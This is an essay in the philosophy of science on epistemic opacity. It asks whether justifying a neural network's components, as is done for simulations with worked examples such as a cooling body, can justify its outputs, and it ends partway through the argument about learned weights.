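# Whether justifying a neural network's components can justify its outputs

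## What epistemic opacity is, and how steps differ from components

In the philosophy of science, a process, usually a computation, is epistemically opaque when the person relying on it does not know all the details that matter. Philosophers first discussed epistemic opacity at length for computer simulations, such as those scientists use to forecast the weather or study how galaxies form. They now also apply the term to neural networks, the programs behind language models and image classifiers. Most of the numbers that determine a neural network's output are set by training rather than by a programmer.

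Suppose a patient takes three medicines and needs a fourth. No handbook covers the combination, so the pharmacist asks a language model, which recommends halving the dose of one of them. If a handbook entry supported the recommendation, it would justify her in believing it, and how the network works would hardly matter. Without an entry, her justification has to come from the output and what she knows about the system that produced it. The computation is far too long for her to retrace, but it might be enough for somebody to have good grounds for trusting the system's parts and the way they fit together. Philosophers of simulation have asked whether such grounds are enough for simulations. The question is harder for a neural network because it is not obvious what its parts are.

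### How a network computes, and how much

A neural network is a very long arithmetical formula. It takes in numbers that encode a text or an image and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function replaces negative numbers with zero. With this function, a unit that receives 0.5 and 2, with weights 0.8 and −0.3, computes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and passes on 0. The units of the next layer do the same with the results. In a language model, the last layer produces a score for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The program uses the scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one.

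Programmers choose the number of layers and units and the form of the arithmetic. The weights, also called parameters, start as random numbers. In training, the program runs the network on an example, such as a stretch of text with the next token hidden, and measures how far the output is from the right one. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After a great many repetitions, the network predicts well. Later training may use another measure of success, such as people's ratings of whole answers, but it also works by adjusting the weights.

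Nobody chooses a neural network's weights for what they stand for. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the trained network as a system in which millions or even billions of parameters jointly approximate some target function. Training also produces the network's internal organisation, so even its makers often cannot tell how that structure turns inputs into outputs. By contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026), scientists mostly use simulations where they can assume established theory and causal connections to some extent, and often turn to machine learning where the causal relationships are unknown or absent.

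A network with one billion weights, which is small by present standards, performs about two billion operations per token, because it uses each weight about once, in one multiplication and one addition. A person who did one operation a second without stopping would need about 63 years for a single token and about 19,000 years for an answer of 300 tokens. This estimate is rough, since it leaves out the operations that relate each token to the earlier ones, and some large networks use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Large simulations pose the same problem. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, mentions coupled ocean-atmosphere climate models that trace 400 years in steps of 30 minutes, which comes to about seven million steps, each with a great many calculations.

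### Humphreys's definitions

The philosopher Paul Humphreys made this inability a topic in its own right. Humphreys (2004), in a passage from *Extending Ourselves* that Beisbart quotes, wrote that in many simulations the relation between the initial and final states is epistemically opaque because most steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification". Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, developed this remark into two definitions that cover processes of any kind.

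- A process is *epistemically opaque* to a knower X at a given moment exactly when there is at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements" that X does not then know.
- It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X exactly when X, being the kind of knower it is, could never know every one of those elements.

Humphreys was answering Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had claimed that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He replied that before the 1940s theoretical science had no means of automating the passage from theory to application so thoroughly that people lost all access to parts of it. Once it had, humans were left to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a situation he called the anthropocentric predicament. (He later wrote with Ramón Alvarado about representations that people cannot interpret, which is a further kind of opacity.)

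Both definitions are relative to a knower, X. Ordinary opacity depends on what X happens to know at the time. It is very common, because a single missing element is enough to produce it, but study can often remove it. A payroll program, for example, may be opaque to the clerk who uses it and transparent to the person who wrote it. Essential opacity depends on what kind of knower X is, so study does not remove it. Humphreys held that simulations are opaque to human beings in this stronger sense, since "no human can examine and justify every element" of the computation, though a being with more speed and memory might be able to. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, accordingly distinguishes between opacity that varies with an individual's knowledge and interests and opacity that varies with the amount and kind of information a whole population of knowers can process.

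Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that "impossible" here cannot mean logically impossible, because there is no contradiction in a human being surveying every step. Reading it as metaphysical impossibility would require an agreed account of human nature. They settle for what people can do with finite time, space and minds, which makes the boundary a practical one. The billion-weight network lies close to it. Two thousand people working without pause could share the arithmetic for one token and finish in about twelve days, if they lost no time handing results from layer to layer. The 300-token answer would take them more than nine years, and the task would be hopeless for a network a thousand times larger.

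Practical limits can make a computation opaque much sooner. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) defines opacity as the inability to survey the steps from a known input to a desirable output in time for the person who has to decide. The pharmacist has to decide this afternoon, so a computation that a team could retrace in twelve days is as opaque to her as one that nobody could ever retrace.

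### Which elements are relevant

Much of the later dispute is about the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". Humphreys said in a footnote that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process, and gave two examples. One mathematician may count a step as part of a theorem's justification, while another leaves it out as trivial. Philosophers have also long disagreed about whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what goes on inside it to know that its display represents something real.

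Beisbart argues that the definition is problematic because the same computation can be divided coarsely or finely. A coarse division of a simulation might treat each calculation of the system's state at a given time as one element. These elements do seem relevant, but a scientist can know a good deal about them, such as their results, and then the simulation is not opaque after all. If the simulation is instead divided into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant, and ignorance of irrelevant elements does not make a process opaque. Defining relevance by each knower's interests does not help, since a process would then not be opaque to anyone who did not care how it worked. The word "know" is also unclear. It could mean knowing that an element exists, what function it has, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct.

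The same choice of grain arises for a network. An engineer can print out the numbers that leave each layer, so the coarse elements are accessible. The corresponding printout from a climate simulation would give temperatures and pressures, but the network's is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers, and it is hard to see what the pharmacist or the engineer could do with them.

Durán and Formanek propose a repair that treats the process as a justification, something like an argument from premises to a conclusion, and takes the relevant elements to be its steps. Knowing the steps means having access to them and being able to survey them, that is, check them in a finite time. This model comes from mathematics. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more than a thousand configurations in their proof of the four-colour theorem, and Thomas Tymoczko called the proof unsurveyable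 because no mathematician could do that by hand. Beisbart grants that the repair escapes his dilemma, because nobody can check the whole computation by hand however it is divided. But he objects that opacity then becomes another name for the familiar problem of *verification*, checking that a program solves the equations of the model. Engineers already have methods for this, such as running the program on cases with known solutions.

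### Opacity as difficulty, and as a matter of degree

Beisbart also thinks that surveying the steps misses something. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may still be unable to say why some variable exceeds 1 at a certain step, because she can know the values at the previous step without grasping that they are the reason. She also cannot say what would have happened if one of the calculations had gone wrong. Beisbart concludes that she lacks understanding, and that an account of opacity ought to include it. He defines the application of a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set the method up and applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose.

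The two halves of that definition have different requirements. One of his examples is a projection from HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, in which the average sea level rises by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. To *know why*, a scientist needs to know the initial state, the model's equations, and that the program solves those equations well enough. She can usually find this out, though checking the program takes work. To *understand why*, she must also be able to say how the figure would change if the model represented clouds differently, or what change would have led to 0.32 metres instead. This is extremely hard without running the simulation again, often many times and with considerable resources.

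Beisbart suggests that his account extends to machine learning. Because difficulty comes in degrees, one can ask whether networks are more opaque than simulations, but he leaves that question to future research. His example gives some reason to expect that they are. A description of the model in terms of oceans and air makes it easy to know why the simulation produced its result. He says that descriptions of the computer's circuits or its individual calculations are too complicated for a human being to know. A network would have a comparably useful description only if someone could say what its internal numbers represent.

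San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* stays closer to Humphreys and reaches a graded notion of opacity in a different way. A process can be more opaque to one person than to another, or to the same person at one time than at another, and one process can be more opaque than a second. Ordinary opacity may shrink to nothing as the knower learns, but essential opacity cannot fall below a minimum set by the knower's nature. San Pedro treats essential opacity as a special case of ordinary opacity, whereas Alvarado, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regards it as different in kind. The disagreement seems to matter little, since anything essentially opaque to X is also opaque to X at every moment.

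More interesting is his claim that scientific practice can lower opacity. A pendulum of length L that makes an angle θ with the vertical obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For swings of any size, he says, one has to solve this numerically, on a computer. For small swings sin θ is nearly equal to θ, and with that replacement the equation has a solution that anyone with some calculus can follow:

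θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t),

where θ₀ is the angle at which the pendulum starts from rest. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge has here turned an opaque process into a transparent one. He considers the objection that the result is no longer a computer simulation, and answers that it still is one if "simulation" covers the choice and simplification of the model as well as the number-crunching. He is less sure about a second worry, that the expert's knowledge may itself be opaque, so that the opacity has moved rather than disappeared.

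The example probably shows less than he wants. The replacement is off by about half a per cent at 10 degrees and by 57 per cent at 90, so the transparent process can replace the opaque one only for small swings, and wide swings remain as opaque as before. The substitution also requires a good approximation, and nobody has a formula of that kind for a language model.

### Steps and components

The elements discussed so far have mostly been steps. A *step* is one operation that the machine performs during a computation. A *component* is a part of the system that many steps use and that someone can assess on its own, such as an equation, a numerical solver or a module of code. The half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits, shows why the difference matters. It has only four possible inputs, so someone who has checked all four cases has grounds for trusting every addition the circuit performs,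 possibly billions of them, barring a hardware fault. Durán and Formanek use the half-adder to make the similar point that a person who already knows how it works may take its result as justified without tracing its inner workings each time. In the same way, a climate scientist can examine a solver once, even though the program uses it at each of seven million time steps.

This suggests a way round the sheer number of steps, which one can call *component justification*: justify an output by justifying the components and the way they are combined, without checking each step. Humphreys had something close to it in view in 2004. In a sentence that Greif quotes, he described transparency as the ability to break up the process between input and output into "modular steps", each of them acceptable "both individually and in combination with the others". (His modular steps are nearer to components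 than to steps in the sense used here.)

Components that are each correct can still produce a wrong output when combined. Suppose one module correctly computes a distance in miles, and the next correctly converts a distance in kilometres into a travel time. The travel time will be wrong because the second module treats the miles as kilometres. So component justification also needs a *composition rule*, which is a theorem, argument or body of evidence that lets us infer from the components' correctness that the output is correct.

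Some components of a network are easy to identify and check. Engineers can test the routine that multiplies and adds, but a successful test shows only that the machine has evaluated its formula correctly, and a correctly evaluated formula can still give bad advice about medicines. The weights are the most numerous components and distinguish a good network from a useless one with the same layout, but a weight of 0.8 is neither right nor wrong by itself. One could instead examine the procedure that set the weights, or larger structures that researchers identify in the finished network, but it is disputed whether either can justify the outputs.

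### Justifying, explaining and understanding

The pharmacist might want any of three things that are easy to confuse. One is a *justification*, a good reason to believe that the patient should take half the dose. Another is an *explanation of the output*, an account of why the network made that recommendation rather than another. The third is an *understanding of the phenomenon*, in this case how the four medicines interact in the body.

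Any of these can occur without the others. Susan has checked her simulation, so she is justified in taking its output to follow from the model, but she still does not understand why it came out as it did. An explanation can also destroy a justification. If the pharmacist learns that the network recommended half the dose because a misprint appeared many times in its training text, she knows why she got the answer but no longer has a reason to believe it. There are still connections. Beisbart notes that understanding why an outcome arose can help people find a bug, and Alvarado, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that opacity matters most when someone is trying to find out how a system fails. Component justification aims at justification, and it needs explanation only to the extent that one must know what a component does before judging whether it does it well.

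Philosophers disagree about what counts as justification. An *internalist* holds that a belief is justified only if the believer can give reasons for it, at least on reflection. An *externalist* holds that facts the believer is unaware of can justify a belief. The best-known version of externalism, Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, requires only that the belief come from a process that yields mostly true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows why it does. If someone reads a good thermometer without knowing how it works, a reliabilist will say that her belief about the temperature is justified. An internalist will want a reason, though it need not concern the inside of the instrument. For example, she could say that the thermometer has agreed with three others all week.

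These positions lead to different ways out of a sceptical argument that Durán and Formanek draw from Humphreys's definitions. The argument's premise is that a person is justified in believing the result of a computation only if she can survey every step of it. Nobody can do this for most simulations. It follows that nobody is justified in believing their results. Durán and Formanek drop the requirement to survey every step and develop a form of reliabilism for computers, which they call computational reliabilism. Component justification still requires people to examine something, but it replaces billions of steps with a list that people can get through. It should appeal to internalists, because the grounds for trusting a solver or a circuit are reasons that someone can state. Externalists can accept the same grounds as evidence that the whole process is reliable, and may then ask how much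 they add to a good record of past answers. The pharmacist will not have examined any components herself, so any such reasons are held by other people, and internalists still have to say whether she may rely on them.

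## Justifying a simulation through its components

A simulation's parts are much easier to list than a network's because people wrote most of them down before the program ran. They include the equations, the values of the constants, the method of solution and the modules of code. There are also far fewer components than computational steps, and a team can divide them among its members.

In *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, Newman (2015) draws a bolder conclusion from an idea much like Humphreys's modular steps. He argues that a large program becomes opaque when its builders fail to divide it into manageable components, not through size alone. Nobody can check every path through a large program, but he thinks nobody needs to if the software has a good architecture, because programmers can then find and correct their errors and add new components in an orderly way.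 Newman presents this as an objection to Humphreys, but both could be right, since Humphreys was mainly concerned with steps and Newman is concerned with components.

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon illustrated the benefits of modules with a parable about two watchmakers. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, retells it before arguing that it misleads people about simulations. Both men build watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus adds one part at a time, and whenever the telephone rings, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and so on, so a call destroys only the subassembly he is working on. If there is a one per cent chance of a call while either man fits a part, Tempus will finish about one watch in 23,000 attempts, whereas Hora will finish nine subassemblies out of ten.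 Modules limit the damage from a programming error in the same way. If the error lies inside one module, a programmer can repair and retest that module and leave the others alone.

### Four conditions

Component justification, as described so far, makes four demands.

1. Each component that affects the output has a *specification*, which states what the component stands for or is supposed to do, and which someone could give without knowing the output.
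2. There is reason to think that each component meets its specification.
3. A composition rule links the components to the output.
4. Someone can put a bound on the error that remains, and the bound is small enough for the purpose.

The reasons in the second condition can include a mathematical proof that a method works, a laboratory measurement of a constant, or tests that a piece of code has passed. The first condition requires a complete list of components, which is harder to produce than it looks. Imbert (2019), in *The Multidimensional Epistemology of Computer Simulations*, lists many places where a simulation can go wrong, without claiming to be exhaustive. Physical interference can flip a single bit in the hardware. The code may not do what its programmers believe it does, and the algorithm may be poorly suited to the equation or to the machine's architecture. Errors can also enter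 through *discretization*, which replaces continuously varying quantities with values at separate points in space and time.

### A cooling body

A small simulation can meet all four conditions. A body at 90 degrees stands in a room at 20 degrees, and someone wants to know its temperature ten minutes later. By Newton's law of cooling, the body loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature T and that of the room:

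dT/dt = −k(T − 20),

where t is the time in minutes and k is 0.1 per minute. This equation has an exact solution, T = 20 + 70e^(−0.1t), which gives 45.75 degrees after ten minutes. Most simulations solve equations for which nobody has such a formula. Here it lets us see how well the computer does.

Euler's method, the simplest way of solving the equation step by step, treats the rate of cooling as constant during each step. At the start the body is losing 0.1 × 70 = 7 degrees a minute, so with one-minute steps the method puts it at 83 degrees after the first minute. It is then losing 6.3 degrees a minute, which takes it to 76.7. After ten minutes the result is 44.41, which is 1.34 degrees too low because the real rate of cooling falls during each minute. Half-minute steps give 45.09, which is 0.66 too low, and quarter-minute steps give 45.43, which is 0.33 too low.

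So the error roughly halves whenever the step does. A theorem about Euler's method explains why. The error that a single step introduces is proportional to the square of the step's length, so a step half as long introduces about a quarter of the error. There are twice as many steps, and the total therefore comes to about half. The theorem also sets a limit to the total, which for this equation is

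(hM/2k)(e^(kt) − 1),

where h is the length of a step and M is the fastest that the rate of cooling itself changes, here 0.7 degrees per minute per minute. For one-minute steps the limit is 6.0 degrees. This is pessimistic, as the real error is 1.34, but it holds without anybody having read a single step, and steps of one second bring it down to about 0.1 degrees.

The theorem also helps the programmer estimate the error when nobody knows the exact answer. If halving the step halves the error, the two runs should differ by about the error remaining in the finer one. The runs with one-minute and half-minute steps differ by about 0.7 degrees, and the finer one is off by 0.66. The same comparison can expose a mistake in the program. If the programmer had shortened the steps to half a minute but left in a full minute's cooling for each, the second run would have given 28.51 degrees, and she would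 have seen from the jump from 44.41 that something was wrong. She could do the same for ten million steps, but she would then also need to bound the rounding errors, which are negligible here.

### Verification and validation

Verification covers only part of this work. Engineers and climate scientists also check whether the model fits the real system well enough for its purpose, which they call *validation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides verification into code verification, which establishes that the program carries out the intended algorithm, and solution verification, which establishes that the algorithm's output is close to the true solution of the equations. The components of the cooling example fall under these headings as follows.

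| Component | Specification | Reason to think it meets it | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of cooling | Describes how fast such bodies lose heat | Measurements on similar bodies | Validation |
| k = 0.1 per minute | Fits this body in this room | A separate, timed cooling run | Validation |
| Euler's method | Approximates the equation's solution | The theorem, and runs with shorter steps | Solution verification |
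| Code | Carries out Euler's method | Inspection, and cases with known answers | Code verification |

The halving of the error supports the solver and the code, but not the value of k. If someone had typed 0.01 instead of 0.1, the runs would also have converged, but to 83.34 degrees. If the true value for this body were 0.12, its temperature after ten minutes would be 41.08 degrees, and an exact solution with k = 0.1 would be wrong by 4.7 degrees. The composition rule therefore has two parts. The theorem justifies the step from the equation, the solver and the code to an approximate solution, and the evidence for the law and for k justifies applying that solution to the body. The error bound also has two parts, so an uncertainty of one per cent in k, for example, adds about 0.26 degrees to the solver's error.

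Both activities are harder for large simulations. Scientists often use a simulation because they have no exact solutions for the cases that interest them, so they rely heavily on refining the grid, as in the comparison of step lengths. Validation mainly means comparing the output with observations, which are often sparse. Scientists can still compare a subsystem's output with a relevant experiment. Component justification is most useful here because it can support an output that nobody can check directly.

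Frigg and Reiss relied on the distinction between verification and validation when they denied that simulations raise new philosophical problems. In their view, whether the model is appropriate is a question that arises for any scientific model, and whether the solution is correct is a question for mathematics. The two questions can be answered separately in the cooling example. Much of the criticism of component justification comes from philosophers who doubt that this is possible in large models.

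### Holism about climate models

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that complex simulation models face a form of *confirmation holism*, in which scientists can confirm or reject the whole model but cannot assign credit and blame to its parts. Their main example is the general circulation model, which computes the global movements of the atmosphere and oceans. Such models contain many *parameterizations*, simplified sub-models that stand in for processes too small or too complicated to compute directly, such as cloud formation. They use "analytic understanding" to mean the ability to say how much each sub-model contributes to a model's successes and failures, and they consider this extremely difficult or even impossible to achieve for climate models.

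O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, describes the three features that the claim rests on. The first is *fuzzy modularity*. The modules of a climate model act on one another throughout the run, so the output comes from their interaction rather than from combining each module's finished results. If a new cloud scheme changes the model's response to aerosols (fine particles in the air), the cause may be the scheme itself or the way it interacts with the chemistry or the vegetation. Developers also build and test each parameterization against those already in the model. The second is *kludging*. A kludge is an inelegant, often poorly understood piece of code that somebody added because it improved the model's performance at the time. The third is *generative entrenchment*, a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt. It means that later components come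 to depend on earlier ones, including kludges, until the earlier ones are very hard to replace.

If this is right, large models fail the second condition, because nobody can judge a sub-model on its own merits. They would probably fail the third too, because nobody could predict how the whole will behave from a list of good sub-models. Lenhard and Winsberg's evidence comes from projects in which many groups run their models on the same task. In the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989, 31 groups used the same sea temperatures and ice cover. The organisers hoped to trace the models' strengths and weaknesses to their components. According to Lenhard and Winsberg, they had only limited success, and by the third phase of a successor project the aim had almost disappeared from the plans.

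Lenhard extends the argument to simulations in general. His main reason is *tuning*, the adjustment of parameters until the model as a whole behaves as it should. For example, a climate model may have a parameter that controls how much moisture the air takes up. This parameter often has no direct physical interpretation, and modellers judge its value by results such as the average cloud cover in the tropics. A cloud scheme typically has more than two dozen parameters, most without a clear physical meaning. Modellers set each one while taking the others as given, so errors in different parts of the model come to compensate for one another. Lenhard finds the same practice in thermodynamics and quantum chemistry. He thinks scientists cannot simply give up tuning, because adjustable parameters let simulations handle cases that theory alone cannot.

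Newman replies that the 2010 paper describes bad engineering. He argues that kludges are latent defects, and that shortcuts early in a project create what programmers call *technical debt*, meaning errors and extra maintenance that continue for years. He cites a study of a large, long-lived program in which defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within one component, and were six to eight times as likely to persist from one release to the next. On this view, Lenhard and Winsberg have found a reason to build climate models better but have not shown that complex models must be opaque.

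Lenhard accepts that clean, modular code is possible in principle, but he does not think scientists can expect it in practice. Requirements change during the work, time is short, and teams have to use modules that other people wrote. He describes chemical engineers who use a commercial package to simulate an absorption column, a tall steel vessel used in chemical processing. They cannot see the package's code, which their colleagues generally believe to be poor, so they adjust their own code around it until the simulation gives the right results for known cases.

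Newman seems to have the stronger argument about what is possible. But someone who wants to rely on an existing model needs to know how its builders made it, and good practice elsewhere will not help her. Newman's reply is also much stronger against kludges than against tuning. A module can have clean code, full documentation and a well-defined interface, and still contain a moisture parameter whose value compensates for a mistake in the cloud scheme. Lenhard himself allows that holism comes in degrees. In his draft, he writes that modularity "degenerates" in simulation modelling, but the abstract of the published version of *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* has the milder "tends to degenerate".

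O'Loughlin answers Lenhard and Winsberg with cases in which scientists did trace errors to components. At the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, a model's surface temperatures came out too high when scientists supplied new emissions data. They ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the components that produce clouds were the main cause. An earlier study by Gleckler and colleagues, part of the 1989 project, examined 15 models. In some of them, the implied flow of heat in the ocean ran the wrong way across much of the Southern Hemisphere. The scientists suspected the clouds, and when they used observations to correct the models' figures for the effect of clouds on radiation, the heat flowed in the right direction.

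O'Loughlin also offers a different explanation for the earlier failures, which is that comparing dozens of models may be harder than understanding one. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed, as a "first law of climate modeling", that modellers who want to understand cause and effect should change only one thing at a time. The 31 groups could not follow this rule, because their models differed in many ways at once and most of the knowledge about each model stayed with the team that had built it.

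A holist could insist that the cloud components were to blame only in conjunction with the rest of the model. O'Loughlin points out that a holist could say this whatever scientists discovered, in which case Lenhard and Winsberg would have had no reason to look at the record of the intercomparisons. His cases count against the claim that diagnosis is impossible, but component justification needs more than diagnosis. The scientists in these cases started from a visible discrepancy and could rerun or correct the model until it went away. Someone who relies on a forecast has no discrepancy to investigate. She needs grounds for thinking that components which passed separate tests will work correctly together, and the ability to find a faulty component after a failure provides only some of those grounds.

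Repairing a model raises the same difficulty. *Fixing High-ECS Models*, a 2022 conference abstract, concerns recent climate models that produced an inappropriate value for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. It discusses whether holism undermines attempts to find the cause and fix these models piece by piece.

### Errors that cancel

A model can also give good results because two of its components are wrong in opposite directions. For this kind of reason, Eric Winsberg holds that verification and validation are not separate activities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Modellers choose equations partly for how well they describe the phenomena and partly for how easily a computer can handle them, and sometimes to cancel discretization errors.

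The cooling body also illustrates this. Suppose an analyst does not know k but has measured the body's temperature after ten minutes as 45.75 degrees. She uses Euler's method with one-minute steps and adjusts k until the program gives that temperature. The resulting value, k = 0.0952, is almost five per cent too low, which exactly offsets the method's tendency to cool the body too fast. Shorter steps would solve her equation more accurately but make the predicted temperature less accurate. Half-minute steps give 46.40 degrees, and the result approaches 47.03 as the steps get shorter still. The equation with her value of k would fail validation, and the solver is inaccurate, but together they give the right answer.

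One reply is to treat the tuned k and the one-minute step as a single component. Together they form a rule for finding the temperature one minute later. For this equation the rule is exact at every whole minute and from any starting temperature, so the pair has a specification and meets it. Because this justifies only the pair, the analyst may not change the step length, substitute a better solver or report 0.0952 as a property of the body.

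The encyclopedia's example from real science is the Arakawa operator. Early simulations of the atmosphere broke down after some weeks of simulated time, and in the 1960s the meteorologist Akio Arakawa prevented this by changing how the equations were written on a grid. In two-dimensional flow, his operator provably conserves the total energy and a quantity that measures the strength of the eddies, as the original equations do. The proof gives the operator a specification of its own. Winsberg is right that scientists cannot always validate the equations first and verify the solution afterwards. They can still justify the combination of equations and solution method if they know what it is supposed to do, but if they know only that it fits the data they tuned it to, they have no reason to expect it to work anywhere else.

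### More paths than anyone can test

John Symons and Jack Horner, as quoted in the encyclopedia, estimate that a typical scientific program has more than a hundred million paths through it, and conclude that testing them all is intractable. A program branches wherever it does one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not, and 30 independent branches give 2³⁰ paths, or about a billion. However, a machine that tested a thousand paths a second would get through a billion in 12 days. For 60 branches it would need about 37 million years, and somebody would have to know the right result for every path.

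Symons and Horner add that statistics may not help either. A thermometer that reads correctly at 40 degrees will probably be nearly right at 41, so we can infer a good deal about the readings in between from a few checks. But a program that is correct for 40 may fail completely for 41, because a condition sends it down an untested path. Conventional methods of estimating error may therefore not apply to software, and we could locate the errors only by testing every path.

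Newman answers that nobody has to test every path in well-architected software. For example, suppose the 30 branches lie in ten modules with three branches each. Each module then has eight paths, so 80 tests cover all the modules, with some further tests for the connections. This works only if a module's behavior depends solely on the inputs it receives through its interface. If the path taken through one module can affect another without going through the interface, a tester may have to return to the billion combinations. How serious an objection the number of paths is to component justification therefore depends on how modular the program is, which is the question Lenhard and Winsberg raised about climate models.

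The statistical part of the argument also seems too strong. If a tester randomly draws 3,000 of the cases the program will be used on, and it gets all of them right, she can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in no more than about one such case in a thousand. This holds however irregular the program's internal structure is. But she has to know the correct answers, and the future cases have to be of the same kind. The test supports the program as a whole, so it is closer to computational reliabilism than to a justification through components.

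### Whether warrants pass from experts to results

In practice nobody checks every component herself. The analyst of the cooling body takes the theorem from a textbook and the value of k from a colleague, and she uses a programming language written by people she has never met. Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms defend this reliance with an idea from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Burge holds that, other things being equal, people have an *entitlement* to rely on their senses and on what others tell them without first having evidence that these sources are reliable. He applied the idea to mathematical proofs that use a computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barberousse and Vorms extend it to simulations, arguing that a simulation's results are trustworthy because a chain of warrants connects them to the experts, the methods and the underlying mathematics.

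Symons and Ramón Alvarado have two objections. First, Burge's argument requires the computer to pass on the mathematician's warrant without adding anything of a different kind. The warrant for a computer-assisted proof might be purely mathematical throughout, but a simulation's result also depends on questions that only experience can settle, such as whether an approximation is good enough for the case. Second, they doubt that a machine inherits the warrants of the methods its builders used. Even though we trust the rules of mathematics, we want evidence that a person is good at mathematics before we trust their work. Symons and Alvarado think a simulation likewise needs its own evidence of reliability. Complex simulations often combine parts that nobody has combined before, so a good record for each part may not be enough to justify trusting the whole.

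These objections are convincing against anyone who thinks that warrants pass to the result automatically. The theorem about Euler's method applies to any program that carries out the method correctly, and whether the analyst's program does so is an empirical question. But the third condition requires evidence about the combination, and the analyst has some. When she ran her program with half the step, the error behaved as the theorem implies it should. Component justification is therefore compatible with what Symons and Alvarado say about artifacts, provided that people test the assembled program as well as its parts.

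Barberousse and Vorms are still right that different people hold the reasons for trusting a simulation. The analyst can use k without knowing how to measure it, and the colleague who measured it need not understand Euler's method. If the colleague is competent and reports the measurement honestly, the analyst has an ordinary reason to rely on it. Symons and Alvarado also want an account of how a scientist who trusts an opaque simulation differs from someone who believes an oracle. One difference is that, for each part of the simulation, the scientist can find someone who knows what that part is supposed to do and how it could have failed.

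### What the strategy establishes when it works

If all four conditions hold for the cooling body, the analyst can believe that its temperature after ten minutes will be within about a degree of 45.1, allowing 0.7 degrees for the solver and 0.26 for k. She can believe this without having examined the 20 steps of the calculation. Her conclusion can be no better supported than the law and the value of k it depends on. The calculation by itself also does not give her any understanding of why bodies cool.

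A large climate model meets the conditions for component justification in some parts and not in others. Lenhard distinguishes its "dynamical core", which applies established theories of fluid motion and heat, from what climate scientists call "the physics", the parameterizations for clouds, convection and other processes that the core does not fully specify. The core's equations have a specified meaning, and scientists can refine its grid and compare the results. Scientists set many of the parameters in the physics according to how the whole model behaves, so for these parts they have to depend much more on tests of overall performance. Some useful components, such as the artificial viscosity that modellers give to a simulated fluid, do not describe anything real. How strongly component justification supports a forecast depends on how much each kind of part contributes to that forecast.

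The strategy is most valuable for cases that nobody has observed. To predict how a body that starts at 80 degrees cools in a room at 15, the analyst can use the same law, solver and code, and only has to check that k still applies and work out a new error bound. Because she knows what the law describes and in what range it holds, she can also tell that she shouldn't use it for a body at 600 degrees, even if the program has been right about every cooler body so far. A body that hot loses much of its heat by radiation, which increases far faster with temperature than Newton's law allows.

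## The case against: learned parameters have no specified meaning

If the analyst of the cooling body had typed 0.01 for k, anyone with a thermometer and a clock could have shown that she had made a mistake, without looking at her forecast. It is hard to say what the corresponding mistake would be for a weight in a neural network. Several philosophers have written about parts of this difference, and their points can be combined into an argument that component justification fails for networks.

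1. To justify a component, one needs a standard that it can meet or miss, and that someone could state without appealing to the output of the whole system.
2. The components that distinguish a trained network from a useless one with the same layout are its weights.
3. The only standard for a weight is how well the whole network performs with that weight in it.
4. So nobody can justify a weight separately from the whole network (from 1 and 3).
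5. So nobody can justify a network's outputs by justifying its components (from 2 and 4).

Premise 1 is a version of the demand for a specification, and it is close to Humphreys's requirement that each modular step be acceptable individually. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton asks for more. He wants every input, parameter and calculation in a model to admit an intuitive explanation. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, complains that he does not say what kind of explanation would be enough. For the purpose of justification, the explanation at least has to tell us when the parameter would be wrong. Landgrebe and Smith come close to premise 3 when they write, in a passage that Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, quotes, that "there is no inherent meaning to the hidden nodes" of a network. (The hidden nodes are the units between the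 input and the output.)

### Different weights, same function

Consider a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies x by 2 and applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output multiplies the result by 3. The network therefore computes

3 · ReLU(2x).

A second network has the same layout but different weights, and computes

1.5 · ReLU(4x).

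The networks 3 · ReLU(2x) and 1.5 · ReLU(4x) both give 6x when x is positive and zero otherwise. They agree on every input, so no test of their outputs could favour one over the other. More generally, (a/c) · ReLU(cwx) equals a · ReLU(wx) for any positive number c.

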